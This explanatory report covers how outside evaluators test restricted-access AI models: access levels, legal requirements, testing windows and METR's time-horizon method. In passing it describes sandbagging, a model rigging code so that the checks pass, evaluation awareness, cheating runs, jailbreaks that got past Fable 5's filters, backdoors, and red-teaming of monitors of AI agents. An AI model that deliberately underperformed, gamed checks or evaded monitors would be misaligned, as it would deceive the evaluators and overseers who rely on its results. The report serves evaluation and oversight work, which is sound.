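# Independent capability evaluation of restricted-access AI models: access, test domains and comparison

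## Why some AI models can be tested only by permission

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by setting it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or breaking into a practice computer network, and scoring the results. Companies use the scores when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge how a new model might affect national security. Academic researchers have mostly tested open models, whose inner workings anyone could download and examine. Many of the strongest models of 2026 are not open, and some are not sold to the public. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer, has to ask the developer for permission to test one of these models, and since June 2026 the US government has sometimes had a say in the decision as well.

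### What the tests measure

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It separates dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do serious harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, or add filters that block them, and safeguard evaluations test these defences. In the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the general version of such a test looks for a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the defences) that works on everything. A narrower version might check whether the biology filters stop a model from helping someone create a new pathogen.

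A model's score on one kind of test is a poor predictor of its scores on others. For example, a model may be able to write a working cyberattack but never do so unprompted, and a filter may block users who ask for one. The model will look harmless when tested through the filter, but anyone who gets past the filter can still use it to write the attack.

A good deal of the published outside testing comes from five organisations. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies but gets a lot of free use of their models. The UK AI Security Institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that has built up its testing since November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce and tests both models and their safeguards. SecureBio works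 on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

### A small example

Suppose a tester gives a model the code for an online shop that charges sales tax twice on some orders, and tells it to find and fix the fault. Automatic checks then test whether the fix works.

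A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold (or harness) to open the shop's files. The scaffold shows the model the task and the available tools, runs whatever command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats this until the model submits an answer. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during the attempt, measured in word fragments called tokens. If tracing the tax fault takes 300,000 tokens and the budget is 200,000, the model fails mostly because of the budget.

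Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Here the tester might reword the instructions, add a debugging tool or raise the budget. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists more intensive methods, including fine-tuning, which is further training on similar tasks. Even with these methods, the institute's staff thought they were far from being able to claim that they had come close to the most a well-motivated user could get from a model. They also considered the science too new for a test to certify a model as safe. Testers can also overstate a model's ability, for example by perfecting the scaffold on the tax fault and then scoring the model on the same fault. The institute therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

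Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought. In the shop example, the model might write that the checks cover only one product, so a line of code that sets that product's price would pass. A careful reader of the finished code could catch that trick. A model that found the fault and deliberately left it alone is much harder to catch. Researchers call this sandbagging, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has occurred in experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside organisations direct access to the chain of thought, partly because sandbagging might be visible only there.

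Two more terms describe which version of a model the tester receives. Developers save copies of a model during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. If the tester receives a checkpoint from three weeks before release, the model customers get may be better or worse at the shop program than the tester's score suggests. If the fault in that program were a security hole instead of a tax error, the public model might refuse to work on it and score zero, even though its underlying skill was unchanged. To measure that skill, the tester needs a safeguards-off version, from which the developer has removed the refusal training, the filters or both. Developers call these versions "helpful-only" or "railfree".

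How far the tester can see inside is a separate matter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the tester sends in the shop program and gets a repair back.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. (The paper predates the models that reason at length before answering, but a view of an otherwise hidden chain of thought seems to belong here.)
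- **White-box access** opens up everything: the weights, which are the numbers that store what the model has learned, the activity inside it as it works, and the ability to train it further.

With white-box access, the tester could train the model on a few hundred similar faults and see whether a dormant skill appears. Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible inputs to try, and because a tester who sees only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

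### Four ways a model stays out of reach

Companies use new models internally before anyone else does, usually for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April 2026. During that time, outsiders would not have known there was a model to test unless Anthropic had told them.

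Anthropic then applied a second kind of restriction to the same model, releasing it only to chosen partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and that it did not plan a general release. OpenAI had similarly withheld its GPT-2 model at first in 2019, for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake text, as Fortune (2026) recalled. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 new organisations. The programme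 confined partners to defensive security work, so joining it did not make them evaluators.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on. Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that this happens in under 5% of sessions. It would hardly affect a test of ordinary programming, but a test of hacking would mostly measure the filters and Opus 4.8. Public tests are therefore least informative about the most restricted abilities. When Anthropic ran its own hacking tests on Fable 5 with the filters set to block requests outright, the model made no progress,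 while the company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model in the world.

Three days after that launch, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for the company (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On its face, the order would also have shut out foreign evaluators.

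A test result triggered the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. That may well be right, but it is only Anthropic's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order, and the public could not rerun the comparison while Fable 5 was switched off. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, across how many tasks, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could find it.

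Anthropic trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the return as a fragile truce. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations at first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

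### What permission does to the evidence

In most of science, other researchers can try to repeat a surprising result, but with a restricted model they need the developer's agreement. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call this an "evidential inversion": the claims with the largest consequences, such as that a model is safe enough to release, are often the hardest to check. Mythos Preview is one of their examples, even though they regard its disclosure as the most cooperative available anywhere. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies including the UK institute published evaluations. Yet key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

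The developer also chooses which checkpoint the evaluator gets, and for how long. Time matters because the better tests are slow. The AI Security Institute estimates that a round of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Full testing by human experts, or a study of how much a model helps people with a task, can take several weeks. An evaluator with ten days of access can run the automated tests but will probably have to skip the expert testing and human studies.

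The contract excerpts that OpenAI made public in November 2025 also require testers to get written approval before they publish. The excerpts treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential and apply the term "non-public" to individual snapshots of a model. Under a literal reading, an evaluator who worked on an early checkpoint could need permission to publish those results even after the finished model was on general sale. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on what a tester finds. METR (2026) limits knowledge of a non-public model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. This is sensible security, but it must also leave fewer colleagues able to review the work.

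There are good reasons for many of these restrictions. Publishing a set of bioweapons questions with model answers would itself be hazardous. Vishwarupe and colleagues instead want confidential reviewers to see such material and, where that is impossible, want authors to make a weaker claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and calls for outside auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information about the companies as well as their models.

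### From GPT-4 to 2026

The first well-known case already had most of these limits. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version, which could handle longer inputs and was in some cases better at solving problems. The finding therefore applies to a somewhat weaker model than the one the public got.

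The same team tested Anthropic's Claude 2 before its release in 2023, but such testing then seems to have dwindled. In 2024 critics complained that the companies were barely using outside evaluators, and that many people wrongly believed METR had standing access to unreleased models. They also objected to companies counting red-teaming as evaluation. In red-teaming, an expert might spend ten hours or so trying to provoke bad behaviour, whereas a proper test suite could take thousands of hours to build. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. The critics were not entirely right, since Google DeepMind had given outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Those groups still had only black-box access, as did the auditors in the other voluntary outside audits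 that Casper and colleagues knew of at the start of 2024.

Arrangements for outside testing were broader by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints and some of its own test results, and those working on cyber and biological risk tested the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI still decided whether to grant this access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's written safety policy 25% for third-party replication, because the policy provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI deems it necessary.

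In 2026 METR's work also expanded beyond testing models before release. Along with pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it published reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

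## What evaluators need from developers: access levels and legal requirements

"Access" to an AI model can mean anything from a few days of sending prompts through the safety filters to several weeks of work on the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale with three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, to help interpret the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign the Code promise outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the Code leaves much of the detail to judgement.

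None of the five authors lists an AI developer as an employer. They relied on what companies and evaluators had published about past arrangements, and they acknowledge that companies may have privately given evaluators more than was published.

### Model access, information and time

The paper treats these three separately because a developer can be generous with one and stingy with another.

For model access, it uses the same black-box, grey-box and white-box categories as the 2024 audit paper by Casper and colleagues, but defines them slightly differently. Access to a version without safeguards, early checkpoints or even the raw chain of thought counts as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only text. Fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own examples counts as grey-box, as does access to log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model. White-box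 access adds the model's activations (its internal activity) and gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the result. It also lets the evaluator choose the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

Developers can give evaluators four kinds of information: the training data, the way the product runs (its standing instructions, tools and settings), the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, the minimum is a bare statement about what the company found. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A substantial disclosure would add the methods and confidence intervals, and a comprehensive one would include full reports and transcripts. The attestation was better than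 nothing, but METR could hardly have used it to find a mistake in OpenAI's testing.

Whether evaluators can do anything new depends mostly on how much time they have. With three weeks or less, they usually have to rely on tests and tools they already have. They can't design a test for the model, build a scaffold that suits it, or repeat failed runs. Longer access periods take up more of the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and make it more likely that the tested checkpoint will differ from the released model.

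More model access, time or documentation can partly make up for less of another. A developer that can give evaluators only two weeks could share log-probabilities, which give a precise result from fewer attempts. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator with five days, and some problems, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), are hard to detect from outside the model however much the evaluator has read.

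### The three access levels

Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: checkpoints, safeguards-off version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling settings, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss function, direct access to the filters |
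| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
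| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models with low risk | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

An evaluator with AL1 can report what the model did under ordinary prompting, with and without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues call this basic assurance, likely to catch only obvious problems. If the model fails a dangerous task at AL1, a more skilled attacker might still find a prompt that works.

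AL2 makes a negative result more believable. If the model still fails after fine-tuning on similar problems, the most likely explanation is that it can't do the task. The paper calls this level the state of the art because companies have provided various parts of it before. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see log-probabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. This evidence is limited, because it doesn't show that anyone has had full AL2 access to a single unreleased model. The paper found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, or had given an evaluator more than 20 business days, but it still considers AL2 clearly achievable.

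AL3 is mostly untried. In January 2026 the authors knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access, so the evidence for its value comes from open models. (The employee-like access that OpenAI tried in November 2026 is a different route to some of the same information.)

### How missing access leads to wrong conclusions

The worst mistake in a safety test is a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. Poor access can cause false negatives, and it can also make a model look more capable than it is.

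Without a version of the model that has its safeguards off, an evaluator may mistake refusal for inability, as with the security hole in the shop program. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 questions about handling viruses and answers the other ten badly, the evaluator also can't tell how well it would answer all 100 for a user with a jailbreak.

Without the raw chain of thought, an evaluator may miss sandbagging. They may also not realize that a model is behaving well because it has noticed the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in testing. Someone who saw only its answers might have concluded that it was honest. A summary of the reasoning may not be enough, because it could omit the one sentence that matters. Evaluators who can't see the reasoning may also overestimate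 a model's capabilities if they miss a trick like the fixed price in the shop example.

Knowing how a model was trained helps an evaluator interpret both good and bad scores. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which would lead the evaluator to overrate its skill. If the developer removed most virology from the data, a low score may be accurate for the current model but a poor guide to what it could do after someone fine-tuned it on virology papers. This matters most for open models and for those that customers can fine-tune. An evaluator who doesn't know about the removal might also conclude that models of this size are bad at virology.

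Evaluators also need the model version to stay fixed. Suppose a tester doubles the token budget in the second week and the score rises from 30% to 45%. If the developer replaced the checkpoint without telling anyone, the tester will wrongly attribute the new model's improvement to the larger budget. After release, an unannounced change may also cause a second team repeating the test to get a different result and blame the first team's methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. It also recommends automatically monitoring the developer's service for unannounced changes.

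Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, can decide the result of a test. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the evaluator will more likely than not report that the model can't do it. With 100 attempts, which a patient attacker would make, that chance falls below 1%. Log-probabilities help when the test is multiple-choice, because the evaluator can directly read the probability, such as 5%, that the model assigned to the right answer. They help much less when success depends on thousands of tokens of work, as in a long attack.

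### How long evaluators have had

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing windows that companies and evaluators had made public by April 2026. An AI model did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong, though most come with a quotation from the original report. These are the entries from 2025 and 2026:

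| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September, a week before release |
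| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; actual window shorter |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

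The proposal's lowest level requires 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, which is more time than almost any evaluator on this list is known to have had. Only the GPT-5 evaluation comes close, and METR described it as taking three weeks. There is also no sign that access windows were getting longer. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

The list is probably not representative, because many companies and evaluators never state a duration, but it includes one clear example of a window that was too short. Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. This avoided a result that Apollo did not trust, but it meant that the model came out on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo.

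The 20-day figure has some support outside the EU. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says that evaluations of substantially new systems often need at least that long. A developer that finishes its model a week before launch can't give evaluators 20 days with the final version, but it could give them an earlier checkpoint for a month and then the final version for a short repeat of the most important tests. The repeat would at least show whether the main results still held.

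### White-box access and the security objection

The Apollo cases also show why some evaluators want access to a model's internal activations. When a model behaves well in a test it may have recognised, more tests of the same kind won't reveal much about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and its chain of thought may not mention the suspicion. With access to the activations, evaluators can train a probe, a small program that checks them for patterns associated with, for example, lying. If the probe responds strongly while the model gives an innocent answer, the evaluator has a reason to investigate.

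Other white-box methods alter the model by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction or changing its weights slightly, so that the evaluator can see whether a hidden ability appears. In research on open models, these attacks have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. This is good evidence that white-box access can reveal more, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a week with an unfamiliar and much larger model. Probes can also be wrong, so I expect them to supplement behavioural tests rather than replace them.

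Developers have serious reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators this access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and gradients and activations could make it possible to recover some of its weights. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a real cyberattack. A leaked list of filter weaknesses would also help attackers. An evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally pass trade secrets between them.

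Charnock and colleagues answer that access can be both deep and controlled. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator runs approved white-box tools through an interface, or the evaluator can work on site. Developers can also borrow protections from other industries:

- temporary accounts that switch themselves off, with each person seeing only what their task requires
- logs of every file opened and operation run
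- screening of staff, and reading rooms for the most sensitive documents.

With tiered access levels, a minor update would need only AL1, and the riskiest methods would be reserved for models where the stakes justify them.

This answer is fairly convincing for AL2, where companies have already tried most of the parts. For AL3, it depends more on immature technology such as secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where two parties can work together without revealing their secrets to each other. Enclaves still require everyone to be online at once, and such privacy tools generally need to become more efficient before they can handle the largest models. The protections also take up the time of security staff, who are likely to be busy just before a launch.

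### What the EU Code asks for

The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law, so a company that doesn't sign the Code has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. As passed in 2024, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

Appendix 3 of the Code, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks before it goes on the market. These risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to go ahead.

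Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, "as appropriate". The listed examples are activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get relevant training data, past test results and an adequate computing budget. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which should help to keep the test questions out of future training data.

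The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, so Charnock and colleagues go too far when they describe it in one place as a requirement. Their claim that AL1 is the minimum, however, may be too lenient. Appendix 3 calls for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation methods and mentions fine-tuning and rate limits among the things to adjust. If an outside evaluation has to meet that standard, black-box access without fine-tuning will often fall short, and the minimum is closer to AL2. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice does not guarantee compliance.

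Under a separate rule that applies after release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. These terms are much better for evaluators than a contract that requires written approval to publish.

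But it covers only models on the market. A company could apparently use a new model internally for six weeks without letting any outsider test it and still comply with both rules. It's also debatable who counts as independent. The Code's definition excludes anyone who depends on the company financially or operationally, or whom the company controls "in reaching conclusions". An evaluator that relies on one developer's free computing credits might struggle to meet it.

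### State laws in the US

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

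Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes or copies away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

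This audit checks compliance and may not involve testing a model. An auditor could find that a developer had followed a weak framework perfectly. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and the developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved whenever it releases a new model. A developer that involved none could presumably say so and still comply. For restricted models, the more useful rule may be that developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from freedom-of-information requests, so the public won't see them.

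The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These are small sums for a company that earns billions, and the embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also law, and DLA Piper (2026) describes all three laws as very similar apart from the audit. All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to check that they do. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

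### Federal arrangements

The federal government has relied on nominally voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would be about 20 business days, roughly the same as the EU's figure. However, the order gives private evaluators no right to this access.

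Little more is publicly known about how the framework operates because the White House has kept it secret. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information. An evaluator therefore can't find out which tests the government runs or what result would delay a release.

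It is also doubtful that the framework is voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government used export controls against Anthropic in the same month, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worried that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that oversight belongs where the public can see and question it.

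CAISI also has agreements with developers that let its staff test unreleased models. The certification vendor AI CERTs reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that the agreements cover both classified and unclassified work. Some developers still declined to share their weights. The agreements probably give CAISI earlier access than most private evaluators get, but outsiders learn only what the government or the developer decides to publish.

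The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports). Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: the company's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

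*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in early December to hire their external auditors by 31 December, with standards for the controls and board reviews to follow in January. On that timetable, the companies will hire auditors before the standards they are supposed to check against are ready. Under the Accord, the auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, which could involve serious attempts to break them or mostly reading documents. The companies will also choose their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

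## Long software tasks: METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, METR had limited time to run its standard test of long software tasks on an early version of the model. METR estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. No earlier model had reached that range, and METR warned that its test could barely measure a model this strong. Longer access would have helped only a little, because METR had too few hard tasks.

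### How METR times a task

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. For example, training a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's suite for Mythos Preview has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the answer as right or wrong.

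METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

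The people METR hires have never seen the task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and thinks its times are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day. A "16-hour task" may therefore be less than two days' work for the engineer who would normally do it.

### Running the model

METR starts with a small development set of tasks, which it uses only for elicitation. It chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as commands in a format the scaffold can't read. The scaffold options include simple general-purpose ones, as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

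The scaffold seems to make little difference to the results. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares three models on the new tasks under both systems and reports almost the same results. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. METR has also tried Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. But all of these comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model trained mostly in its developer's own scaffold could be more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

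METR then runs the model six times on each task in the larger test set. It reports about 1,000 runs in total, although six runs on each of 228 tasks would make 1,368. A run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches its token or time limit, and counts as a success or a failure.

Some of the successes may not be genuine. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that look like cheating, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs before settling their scores. Deciding how to score runs in which the model cheated became a serious problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough.

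### Calculating the time horizon

METR now has a success rate for each task and the time a person needs for it. The model will usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time a person needs to complete it. METR chooses h and β to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. Parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

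A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so the inner bracket is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and an illustrative slope of 0.7 per doubling, a 4-hour task is two doublings below the horizon. Multiplying 2 by 0.7 gives 1.4, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) is about 0.80, so the model should complete the task about 80% of the time. The same formula gives 94% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 64-hour task.

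Real slopes can be much flatter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's curve gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.4. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete a 4-hour task only 69% of the time, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability on shorter tasks.

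A March research note by METR (2026) describes two further steps. First, METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family of similar tasks. For example, a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that has no family. Second, METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts, with some repeated and others left out, and fits the curve again to each sample. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

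### Common misreadings

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works unattended. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one try where a person would need several, and they have to look up less.

The model's chance of success may also differ from 50% on individual tasks of that length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when its estimate of GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who regularly gives a model the same kind of task may therefore find it far more or far less reliable than its horizon suggests.

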